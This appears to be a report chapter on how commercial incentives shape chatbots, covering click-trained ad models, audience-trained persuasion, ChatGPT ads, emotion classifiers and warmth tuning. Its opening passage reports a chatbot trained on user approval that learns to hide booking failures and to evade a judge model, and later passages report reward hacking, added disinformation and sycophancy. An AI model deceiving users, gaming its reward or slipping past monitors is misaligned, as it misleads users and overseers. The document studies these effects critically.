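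The researchers also tried two safeguards. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little, but benchmark scores improved, so the model looked safer than it was. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a plain instruction, written principles or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. These methods often reduced harm, but none was clearly best.

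In the booking conversations, adding the judge stopped the chatbot from telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the chatbot learned to talk them out of booking, which also let it avoid admitting the error. The judge's input included the error, and its instructions explicitly counted hiding one as deception, but it still let many of these conversations through. With a filter like this, training rewards responses that the user approves of and the judge doesn't object to, so it pushes the chatbot towards whatever the judge misses.

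Reading the chatbot's reasoning may not help much either. When the researchers had a trained model reason in writing before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They had to use an extreme prompt to get reasoning of any depth, so this reasoning is weak evidence of what was going on inside the model.

The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often. All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose the 2% figure and planted the cues. They acknowledge that some of the set-up was unrealistic, including the booking tool that never worked. Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems, but those models are also small by current standards. Training on longer conversations, of up to ten turns, was unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm.

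Published evidence from real users shows milder problems. Meta's assistant trained on hearts said goodbye at the wrong moments, which is irritating but not manipulative. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative feedback varied between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could do well by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply. The model in the favourite-colour result also relied on a cue about the situation, but Nie and colleagues' finding is not evidence that Meta's chatbots singled out vulnerable people.

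### Clicks in place of raters

Meta has also trained a model on clicks and released it to advertisers. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, which rewrites advertisements. An advertiser types a text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. The method is almost exactly RLHF, with a different source for the labels:

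| Step | OpenAI's instruction-following models | Meta's ad model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | GPT-3, fine-tuned on demonstrations | Llama 2 Chat (7 billion parameters), fine-tuned on rewritten ads |
| What the labels compare | Replies to the same prompt | Texts for the same ad, with the same image, title and targeting |
| What decides the winner | A paid labeler's ranking | The higher click-through rate |
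| Amount of data | Up to 36 pairs for each of about 33,000 prompts | About 7 million pairs |
| Reward model | Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward minus a KL penalty | Reward minus a KL penalty and a length penalty |

AdLlama's training uses clicks only to decide which of two ad texts is preferred. Before AdLlama, advertisers had already been testing several human-written texts for the same ad, so Meta had records of how each one performed. The team kept texts with at least 2,000 views and, in each pair, marked the one with more clicks per view as "preferred". They also tried training a model to predict the click rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. The rest of the training follows RLHF, except for a length penalty, which the team added because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

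Jiang and colleagues argue that clicks are a less noisy label than one annotator's opinion because thousands of people rate each ad by clicking or not clicking. This is true of ads with very many views, but less so of ads near the minimum number of views. If one text has a true click rate of 3.3% and another 3.0%, and each gets 2,000 views, the better text would get more clicks only about 71% of the time. Such noise may partly explain why the finished reward model picked the winner in just 57% of new pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

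Even this weak reward model was useful. For ten weeks in early 2024, the team randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate good ads. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, rising from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, which suggests that they preferred its output.

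The baseline, an imitation model, had no reinforcement learning, so the test can't separate the benefit of rewarding clicks from the benefit of reinforcement learning with any sensible reward. A model trained on marketing experts' preferences might have done as well. Clicks also stood in for purchases, which the team considered too rare to train on. The reported results don't cover whether the ads became less accurate or whether people were glad they had clicked.

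After enough training, the model showed signs of reward hacking, with the reward still rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. The team responded by choosing an earlier version, based on a second reward model trained on different data and a small round of human ratings. They still needed human judgement to detect when clicks had stopped being a good guide. *RLNVR* (2025), which also trains models on real-world engagement, warns that engagement alone may teach a model to write clickbait, and recommends adding quality constraints and human review.

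AdLlama writes ads for advertisers, but its reward comes from the clicks of Facebook users, who didn't ask for its help and don't expect an ad to put their interests first. A chatbot's user, by contrast, is both the person it is supposed to help and the source of its reward. Jiang and colleagues suggest extending their method to customer-support agents, with satisfaction scores or resolution rates as the reward, and to teaching materials, with test scores. A test score would probably be a better reward than a click, because it measures something the learner wants.

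### Sales, votes and attention in simulation

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded models for winning over an audience and then counted their false and harmful statements. Two models of about eight billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The simpler of two training methods taught the model to imitate the version the majority chose. The other, "text feedback", also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

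The baseline was each model before training. On 1,024 new items for each task, the text-feedback models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of head-to-head contests, where 50% is a tie. GPT-4o then checked the texts for problems:

| Share of texts with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
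| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: encouraging harm | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Most of the rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In another, a model changed the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

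The paper's best-known result is that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The number of Qwen's 1,024 posts that contained disinformation rose from about 17 before training to about 49 afterwards, too large a change to attribute to chance. Llama had the same task and audience, but its count fell from about 80 to 57. Rewarding attention therefore didn't have a consistent effect on accuracy. The audience saw only the competing posts, not the original article, so it couldn't directly reward or punish accuracy.

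Two of the other headline pairings are misleading. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from Llama models trained by different methods. Misrepresentation rose by 5.7% in the model with the 6.3% sales gain. For elections, the 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. Qwen's sales results also fit poorly with the idea of a bargain, because misrepresentation rose by 40% to 57% while the win rate barely moved. That rise could easily be chance, since there were only 9 cases of misrepresentation before training and 13 to 15 after.

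El and Zou repeated their experiments with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by 19% and 18% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harm fell slightly. The firmest conclusion is therefore that training on an audience's choices makes exaggeration and "us versus them" language more common. El and Zou count populism as a harm but accept that it can reflect genuine public sentiment, so some readers will want to discount the increase in populism.

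They also tested the sales pitches on people. Participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. This is good evidence that the simulated audience predicted fairly well which pitch people like. It is weak evidence about sales, because nobody bought anything. A real customer who receives the wrong watch case can return it and leave a bad review, so the need for repeat business might discourage false claims in a way that a single choice between two pitches can't.

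OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service rejected the election task when the researchers tried to train GPT-4o-mini on it. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell or to attract attention.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

A chatbot can earn money from sales without any such training if it carries ads. OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026 to people on ChatGPT's free tier and its low-cost Go plan. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) described a sponsored link with a small picture at the bottom of the chat. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, which is less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October the ads had reached 89 countries and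 over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

Conversations help determine which ads people see. When OpenAI launched the test, it said that it matched ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with ads. It also said that advertisers can't see chats, memories or personal details and get only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. If Ruth asks how to raise a difficult subject with the man she is seeing, ChatGPT could show her an ad for a dating coach. The coach wouldn't learn what she wrote, but her message would still have helped determine which ad she saw.

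EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT selects ads. The system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries and looks for ads that match them. A language model with its own additional training also reads the chat and suggests ads. The system then checks relevance, likely engagement, advertisers' budgets and policy rules, and an auction sets the placement and price. The ad appears below the reply, with a neutral introduction written by another model. The ad models and code are separate from those that produce the answer.

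This separation is a fairly strong barrier within a single conversation. If the answering model never receives the ads or the bids, an advertiser can't pay to change a sentence in the reply. OpenAI makes the broader claim that ads don't influence answers, which it says it optimises for "what's most helpful to you". Separate code can't establish that, because training happens before the conversation starts. A company could keep its ad system entirely separate and still prefer a version of the chatbot whose users click on more ads, or talk more and so see more ads.

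An assistant that shows an ad beside its answer is different from one that has been trained to sell. The first gives Ruth the same advice she would have got anyway, with an ad underneath. The second might tell her that she needs a coach, because replies like that had led to purchases. Showing the ad is still a kind of repurposing, since a system's analysis of her problem now triggers an action that earns the company money. But she can recognise the ad and ignore it, whereas she would have no such warning if the sales pitch were part of the advice.

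OpenAI's statements and the press accounts of its ads contain no evidence that it trained ChatGPT's answers on clicks or purchases, but they don't rule it out or settle the question for other companies' chatbots. They do show that the ad system itself aims at sales. AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports that advertisers can run campaigns that favour clicks likely to lead to a purchase or another action they want. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI also offers tools that measure what people do after they click. The data these tools collect resembles the data Meta used to train AdLlama, so a company that wanted to train an assistant to sell would already have much of what it needed. This is a reason to ask how the data is used, though collecting it isn't evidence of misuse.

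The boundary is also moving as OpenAI expands its advertising. At launch, the company reserved the right to add "additional formats, objectives and buying models", which Battelle read as leaving a great deal open. It has since introduced visual ads, which can appear while a user waits for an image, and signed deals with two advertising-technology companies to fill unused space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

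The biggest change is a test of "Sponsored Agents", which OpenAI announced in September. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that a user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. This is the closest thing in ChatGPT to a chatbot that sells. The click gives the user some notice of who is sponsoring the agent, and the announcement doesn't establish that anyone trained these agents on sales. But a person who has just had careful, neutral help from ChatGPT may carry some of that trust into a conversation with an agent that a business is paying for.

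Subscriptions create a different incentive. People who don't want ads can upgrade to the Plus or Pro plan, or stay on the free tier and accept fewer messages a day, so both ads and message limits give frequent users a reason to pay. OpenAI also promotes its products on other companies' sites and says it shares with its marketing partners identifiers and facts such as whether someone has signed up for the free tier. These ordinary sales methods don't require the chatbot to recommend an upgrade in its answers. Evidence that it does so would have to come from the answers themselves or from the chatbot's instructions and training.

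Outsiders can investigate part of this. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined who sees the ads on the free and low-cost tiers. Researchers could also ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads and count how often the answers recommend an advertiser's product. A difference would suggest that ads were affecting answers. If there were no difference, sales could still have shaped the training, because both kinds of account may use the same model, and only OpenAI's records could rule that out.

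## Detecting emotion and vulnerability

In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to recognise users who would reward bad advice, though nobody had built a tool to find them. Companies do build tools to detect emotion and vulnerability, usually to protect people. An emotion classifier can serve the user or the company, depending on what the company's software does with its score. The company can change how the software uses the score without retraining the classifier or the chatbot.

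### From a message to an action

Suppose Ruth writes late one evening that the chatbot is the only one she can really talk to. A classifier that has learned from conversations labelled by clinicians gives her message 0.34 for emotional reliance, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software compares this with a threshold, say 0.30, and flags her account because her score is higher. The flag then sets off an action, which could be any of these:

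| What the software detects | Protective action | Commercial action |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal thinking | Show a crisis line, or pass the conversation to a safer model | Show an ad for a therapy app |
| Strong attachment to the chatbot | Encourage contact with other people | Send a message the next evening saying the chatbot misses her |
| A very long session | Suggest a break | Offer more messages for a fee |

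OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes all the protective actions in the table. The commercial ones are hypothetical, but they would need no new technology. A companion app could use the same chain to detect that a user is about to say goodbye.

Some replies may both help the user and prolong the conversation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model praises human company, then asks what makes conversations with the chatbot feel easier. The question may help the user think, but it also invites another message. In another example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and the reply says "Let's keep talking." That may well be right for someone so frightened. Both replies would count as successes for engagement if measured by the number of messages, so the wording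 of a reply is weak evidence of its purpose. The way the company judged the reply is more informative. OpenAI judged these replies by how well they followed guidance it had written with mental health experts.

### Setting the threshold

People in serious trouble are a small minority of a chatbot's users, so even a good classifier mostly flags the wrong people. Suppose that 0.15% of a million users depend on the chatbot in an unhealthy way. The classifier catches 90% of them (its *sensitivity*) and correctly leaves alone 99% of everyone else (its *specificity*). The flags then come to

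$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0015 \times 0.90 = 1{,}350 \text{ correct}, \qquad 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.9985 \times 0.01 = 9{,}985 \text{ false}$$

Only 12% of the flagged users are dependent, and the classifier misses another 150 dependent users. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, where it compares its task to testing for a rare disease and accepts some false positives to find a useful share of real cases.

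Whether so many false flags are acceptable depends on the action. If acting gains $b$ with a dependent user and loses $c$ with anyone else, it is worthwhile when the chance that the user is dependent exceeds $c/(b+c)$. This threshold has the same form as the one for harmful replies to gameable users.

A protective team might judge that suggesting a break to someone who needs one is worth 100 times the annoyance of suggesting it to someone who doesn't. It should then act on anyone with more than about a 1% chance of being dependent. A sales team might find that offering a paid plan brings in $6 on average from a dependent user and loses $2 with anyone else, because the interruption drives some people away. It should act only above 25%. With these invented values, the two teams would choose different settings for the same classifier:

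| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 90% and 99% | 50% and 99.95% |
| Correct flags | 1,350 | 750 |
| False flags | 9,985 | 499 |
| Dependent users missed | 150 | 750 |
| Protective team's net benefit (+100 or −1 per flag) | 125,015 | 74,501 |
| Sales team's net revenue (+$6 or −$2 per flag) | −$11,870 | $3,502 |

The strict setting leaves 750 dependent users without help, but the sales team counts them only as missed sales. The team also doesn't count any harm from offering more of the chatbot to the 750 users it does reach, who already depend on it.

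An outsider still can't infer a detector's purpose from its threshold alone. An automated "we miss you" message costs almost nothing, so a sales team might send it to anyone who showed even slight attachment. A protective team would want to be much surer before alerting a parent or calling an ambulance.

The teams also differ in how quickly they find out that a threshold is wrong. A sales team knows within days whether its offers sold, while a crisis service may never learn what happened to the person it tried to help. According to danah boyd's *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), emergency responders don't necessarily tell the service whether someone who was attempting suicide survived the night. Protective thresholds therefore rest more on judgement than commercial ones do.

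### Four moves towards commerce

Crisis Text Line, the American charity that boyd helped to govern, has offered free text-message support from trained volunteers since 2013. When more people write in than the volunteers can handle, software scores the opening messages so that volunteers reach those at greatest physical risk first. The charity's *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* called this algorithm "86% effective" at identifying texters at imminent risk, but gave no rate of false alarms, which move other texters down the queue.

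The charity also founded Loris.ai, a for-profit company that helps customer-service staff calm difficult conversations. The charity needed money, boyd writes, but its board had refused to sell data outright. Instead, the charity let its founder start Loris as a separate company, kept a significant share, and gave Loris controlled access to conversations with identifying details removed. Loris was to use them only to build models for training people. Loris therefore received data and know-how, but the charity's accounts don't mention it receiving the triage algorithm, and boyd says the board rejected any plan involving full access to the charity's systems.

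Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022. EPIC, a privacy organisation that had supported the charity's earlier work on sharing data with academics, objected that commercial use of crisis messages "crosses an ethical line" however they are anonymised. The charity at first pointed out in its defence that it shared no personally identifiable data. Within days it stopped sharing data with Loris and asked the company to delete what it had received, as Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* announced. boyd later regretted voting to create Loris.

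Trujillo (2025), the charity's current chief executive, was more defensive in *Response From Crisis Text Line*, a letter to a medical journal. Trujillo wrote that Loris had accessed no data after early 2020 and that the charity had made no financial gain. Trujillo disclosed having worked for Omidyar Network, which invested in Loris.

Loris went on to sell software that detects emotion in customer-service conversations. CMSWire's *Contentsquare to Acquire Loris AI for Conversation Analytics* describes it as designed to "reduce churn" (the loss of customers) and increase revenue. Loris's chief executive spoke of connecting conversations to "satisfaction, retention, and lifetime value", according to CMS Critic. These aims are very close to the commercial column in the first table, though the customers are talking to businesses rather than to a companion. There is no evidence that the software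 still contains anything learned from people in crisis, but the return or deletion of data, which Trujillo mentions, wouldn't by itself remove what a model had already learned from it.

Cogito's voice-analysis technology moved beyond health care, but there is no sign that patients' recordings went with it. The methods came from Alex Pentland's research at MIT. MIT News' *Watch your tone* reports that his team used pace, tone and similar signals to predict the outcomes of job interviews, investment pitches and dates with 70 to 80% accuracy. Cogito started in 2007 and at first worked mainly in health care. Grants from funders including the US Department of Veterans Affairs and the National Institute of Mental Health helped it develop an app for monitoring depression, and it later worked on detecting post-traumatic stress in returning soldiers.

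Joshua Feast, Cogito's chief executive, said that these uses had helped to prove the technology for customer service. The health version could prompt a clinician to get in touch when it detected signs of withdrawal, while the call-centre version prompts agents to adjust when it detects signs of annoyance or confusion. One health insurer's enrolment rose by 4%, worth a few million dollars in profit, after a study in which agents using the software spoke with 300,000 of its members. MIT News mentions no comparison group, so the software may not account for the whole increase. Feast called the technology a "win-win" because callers were happier speaking with empathetic agents.

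Feast says that he had wanted from the start to help large organisations manage their customers, so Cogito's call-centre work was not a departure from its original purpose. The technology also moved from call centres back to health. Xconomy's *Emotional Intelligence Startup Cogito Spins Out Mental Health Unit* reports that Cogito later split off its mental health work as a separate company, CompanionMX, whose product built on the call-centre system. Cogito kept the call-centre business, for which it had begun a commercial push in 2015.

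Affectiva is a better example of care turning into commerce. Its founders, Rana el Kaliouby and Rosalind Picard, developed software at MIT that reads facial expressions. One prototype, a pair of glasses with a camera, told the wearer whether the other person looked bored or confused. In *Affective Computing and Autism*, el Kaliouby, Picard and Baron-Cohen proposed tools to help autistic people in social situations, and also hoped to improve technology for everyone. But according to *Reading Your Face* (Hackford, 2020), Affectiva attracted investors because of its potential for market research and digital advertising, and Procter & Gamble became an important early partner.

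Affectiva adapted its facial-coding software to analyze people's expressions as they watched advertisements. In a study for Mars, some 1,500 people viewed more than 200 ads, and their expressions helped to predict short-term sales, MIT News reports. The company reused its model and its founders' expertise, but much of the data was new. It collected about 1.7 million facial expressions, and as businesses used the software more, Affectiva gained more data to improve it. The Swedish company Smart Eye bought Affectiva in 2021, and Affectiva now says that 90% of the world's largest advertisers are its customers.

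El Kaliouby responds to worries about misuse by saying that everyone the software analyses must agree to it. The Star's *How much all-seeing AI surveillance is too much?* (2018) reports that the company also turned down money from a CIA-backed venture fund. Consent makes ad testing fairly benign, since participants know that a camera is on them, and nobody is using their mood to sell them something at that moment. But El Kaliouby's longer-term plan was a "mood-aware" internet, in which websites would read people's cues to decide whether and how to approach them, as shop assistants do. A chatbot that waited until Ruth was low before offering her a subscription would fit that description, and a consent form she had clicked through months earlier would do little to protect her.

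The Facebook case comes closest to selling access to people's vulnerability, although it didn't begin as an effort to care for users. In 2017 *The Australian* reported on a 23-page presentation that Facebook had shared with one of Australia's four biggest banks. According to Business Insider, the presentation showed that Facebook could tell when users as young as 14 felt "stressed", "defeated", "overwhelmed" or "anxious". It also described how moods changed over the week.

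Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) called the premise of the article misleading. The company denied offering any tool for targeting people by emotional state and said that its analysis used anonymous, aggregated data and had never been used for ads. It admitted that the research had skipped its normal review. If Facebook's account is accurate, it transferred only know-how, because the bank received general findings but no model or individual data. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, later testified that the company had targeted teenagers by mood. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state*. It is well established that Facebook analysed young people's moods and told an advertiser what it found, but whether it used the findings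 to choose who saw which ads remains in dispute.

### Distress, reliance and age in ChatGPT

OpenAI began looking for distress fairly late. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that in early 2025 its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In October it published its first estimates of how many people showed possible signs of trouble in a given week:

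| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number, if 800 million people use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row. OpenAI called the estimates initial and warned that small differences in measurement can change them significantly. The million-user example makes it clear how much. The classifier there flags 11,335 people, or 1.13% of users, and an analyst has to subtract the expected false flags to recover the true share:

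$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - (1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} - (1-\text{specificity})}$$

With a specificity of 99%, this gives a true share of 0.15%. The same flags would imply 0.04% if the specificity were 98.9%, and 0.26% if it were 99.1%. OpenAI published its estimates without the sensitivity or specificity behind them, which is a reason to treat them as rough. It gave no newer estimates in its February and May 2026 updates.

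Those updates do describe more ways of acting on distress. ChatGPT already notified parents about some safety concerns, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact to be notified if they might need support. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into another. In the company's tests of difficult cases, safe responses from ChatGPT's then-default model improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

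OpenAI keeps these summaries for a limited time, uses them only for serious safety concerns and doesn't intend them for personalisation. This restriction is worth having because a note that someone was desperate last week would help a salesperson as well as a counsellor. Anyone auditing ChatGPT should check which of its systems have access to the notes, whatever the law allows.

In addition to using separate classifiers, OpenAI trains ChatGPT itself to detect distress and adjust its replies. This may work better than a fixed rule, but it is harder to audit because the chatbot can do this without producing a score that anyone can compare with a threshold.

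OpenAI also uses its knowledge of vulnerability to withhold ads. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* and the company's help page on ads both rule out ads near sensitive subjects such as mental health. OpenAI's *Ad policies* lists unhealthy emotional dependence, grief, loneliness and relationship distress, apparently as subjects of conversations that must stay free of ads. Whether Ruth sees an ad for a dating coach may therefore depend on whether the software classifies her as distressed or merely curious.

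To apply this rule, the software has to recognise lonely and grieving people, which an advertiser would also need to do to target them. OpenAI currently gives up ad revenue each time the software flags someone, even by mistake, so it has a steady commercial reason to raise the threshold for flagging. With a higher threshold, more people in trouble would see ads. The rule is also a policy that OpenAI can change. The company described its restrictions as applying during the test and said it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature".

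Age prediction is a better-documented example of the whole chain. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model estimates whether a user is under 18 based on the age they gave, how long the account has existed, when they are active and how their use changes over time. The current help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user discusses. If the model predicts that the user is under 18, ChatGPT limits violent content, romantic role-play and material that promotes extreme dieting, among other things, and turns off ads.

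When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it chooses the safer version, so it needs little evidence to treat someone as a teenager. Adults whom the model mistakes for teenagers can accept the limits or send a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside company that deletes it within seven days. OpenAI also gives up the ads it could have shown those adults, which is some evidence that protection is the real purpose.

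OpenAI says the prediction also lets it "treat adults like adults". Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in late 2025 that OpenAI planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Under such a plan, a classifier that protects teenagers would also help decide who can use a feature likely to attract and keep adult customers. Many adults would welcome the feature, and using the classifier this way isn't repurposing in a strong sense as long as the protection for teenagers stays in place.

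None of these accounts documents a chatbot company using scores for distress, emotional reliance or age to keep users from leaving. OpenAI describes only protective actions, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 of its current and former employees, reported no use of the scores for retention. This is moderately reassuring about OpenAI but weak evidence about the rest of the industry, since a company that used scores this way would have no reason to disclose it.

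People who are strongly attached to a chatbot are also likely to come back to it, so a classifier that detects emotional reliance would probably flag many of the same people as a model that predicts retention. This overlap could tempt a company to use the classifier to increase retention. In research by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. In October 2025, the same month OpenAI published its estimates of emotional reliance, the head of ChatGPT pointed staff to a memo that included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

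## Training chatbots to be warm

*Warmth tuning* means training or instructing a model to sound friendlier and more caring. Developers can use it to set the tone of a chatbot's replies, including those to users whom software has flagged as sad or lonely. A warm reply can comfort a user and also lead them to return.

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot yet again why the man she is seeing hasn't texted. A plain reply might be that nobody can tell from one late text and that she could ask him. A warm reply might give the same advice after saying that waiting like this is horrible. One developer adds the sympathy because Ruth is more likely to take advice from something that seems to care. Another adds it because, if Ruth thinks of the chatbot as a friend, she has a reason to open the app that a better search engine can't give her.

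There is some evidence for the first motive. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared an empathetic exercise-coaching chatbot with an unempathetic one over six weeks. Participants trusted the empathetic coach more, and it tended to raise their step counts more. The evidence is thin, because 18 participants dropped out and participants may have found the empathetic coach slightly less helpful for stress. Still, a chatbot that encourages people to exercise is a fair example of warmth used for wellbeing.

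### Three ways to add warmth

One way to make a chatbot warmer is to rewrite the replies it learns from. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) selected 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT and donated. The selection was spread evenly over six types, such as factual questions, advice and refusals. GPT-4o rewrote all 3,667 of the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and two sizes of Llama.

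The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions. The rewrites had to express empathy and reassurance, use an inclusive "we", and take a familiar tone "suggesting ongoing rapport". Suggesting ongoing rapport goes beyond responding with empathy to something the user has said, because it implies a relationship, which is closer to what a companion app sells.

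To check that the training had worked, Ibrahim and colleagues used a score that compares how probable a reply $y$ is after two kinds of introduction:

$$\text{warmth}(y) = \log P(y \mid \text{“My friend said”}) - \log P(y \mid \text{“The stranger said”})$$

The full version also uses pairs such as "mentor" and "examiner". A reply that is twice as probable coming from a friend scores $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes. Human raters also judged the trained models' replies warmer.

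A cheaper method is to use a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. The Oxford team used one to instruct models to write "as if you were their closest and most supportive friend". A company can change a prompt in minutes without retraining the model, but users can partly undo its effect by asking for a different tone.

The most precise method changes the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes as it processes text. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, took a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and added a fixed list of numbers $v$, a *steering vector*, to the activations $h$ at its 31st layer:

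$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ works like a dial. At 0 the model behaves as usual, positive values make it seek a relationship with the user, and negative values make it distant and formal. To find $v$, the researchers used nearly 16,000 training examples, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. Training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(d\beta\,[\Delta(r_{\text{seeking}}) - \Delta(r_{\text{avoiding}})]\big)$$

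where $\Delta(r)$ is how much adding $dv$ to the activations raises the log-probability of reply $r$, $d$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$, and $\beta$ controls how far the steered model may stray from the original. This is almost the formula that trains a reward model. But here the only thing that changes is $v$, and the random sign makes the vector work in both directions.

Kirk and colleagues tested how well each method's effect lasted when simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation. Prompted models moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered ones moved by less than a quarter of a point. That resistance to change is useful in an experiment, but in a product it could mean that the chatbot keeps acting like a friend after a user asks it to stop.

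Warmth can also arrive without anyone asking for it, as when Meta's assistant grew more cheerful after training on heart reactions.

### What warmth did to accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the original and warm versions of their five models on four sets of questions with checkable answers. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 6.8 points, or 7.43 in a regression that adjusts for differences between tests and models.

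The researchers then expanded each question with a sentence or two about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the chatbot or how much was at stake. In some versions the user also suggested a wrong answer.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| Admiration for the chatbot | 5.24 |
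| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The result for sadness is the most worrying for companion apps, because a warm tone is supposed to help sad users. Anger, happiness and closeness to the chatbot made no significant difference to the accuracy gap, and admiration narrowed it.

Warm models made 11 points more errors when the user stated a false belief, but they also made about 7 points more when the user suggested nothing, so only about 4 points come from extra agreement with the user. Some of the errors were simply incoherent. In one of the preprint's examples, the warm GPT-4o tells the user how special it is that they feel comfortable sharing, then names the Second World War as the deadliest war without US involvement and adds that the US played a significant role in it.

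The abstract gives a much larger figure, an increase of 10 to 30 points, but none of the averages in the table is above 12.1, and several are below 10. The regression, which helps to explain the difference, estimates that warmth multiplied the odds of an error by $e^{0.4266}$, or about 1.53. That would raise an error rate of 4% to 6%, 20% to about 28%, and 35% to about 45%. A multiplier of 1.53 can't add more than 10.6 points to any starting rate, so increases near 30 must come from particular models, tests and messages that did far worse than average. In the preprint, one model's accuracy on unmodified questions fell by only 4.8 points, from 78.5% to 73.7%. The averages of 7 to 12 points therefore summarize the results better than the abstract's range, which is best read as describing bad cases.

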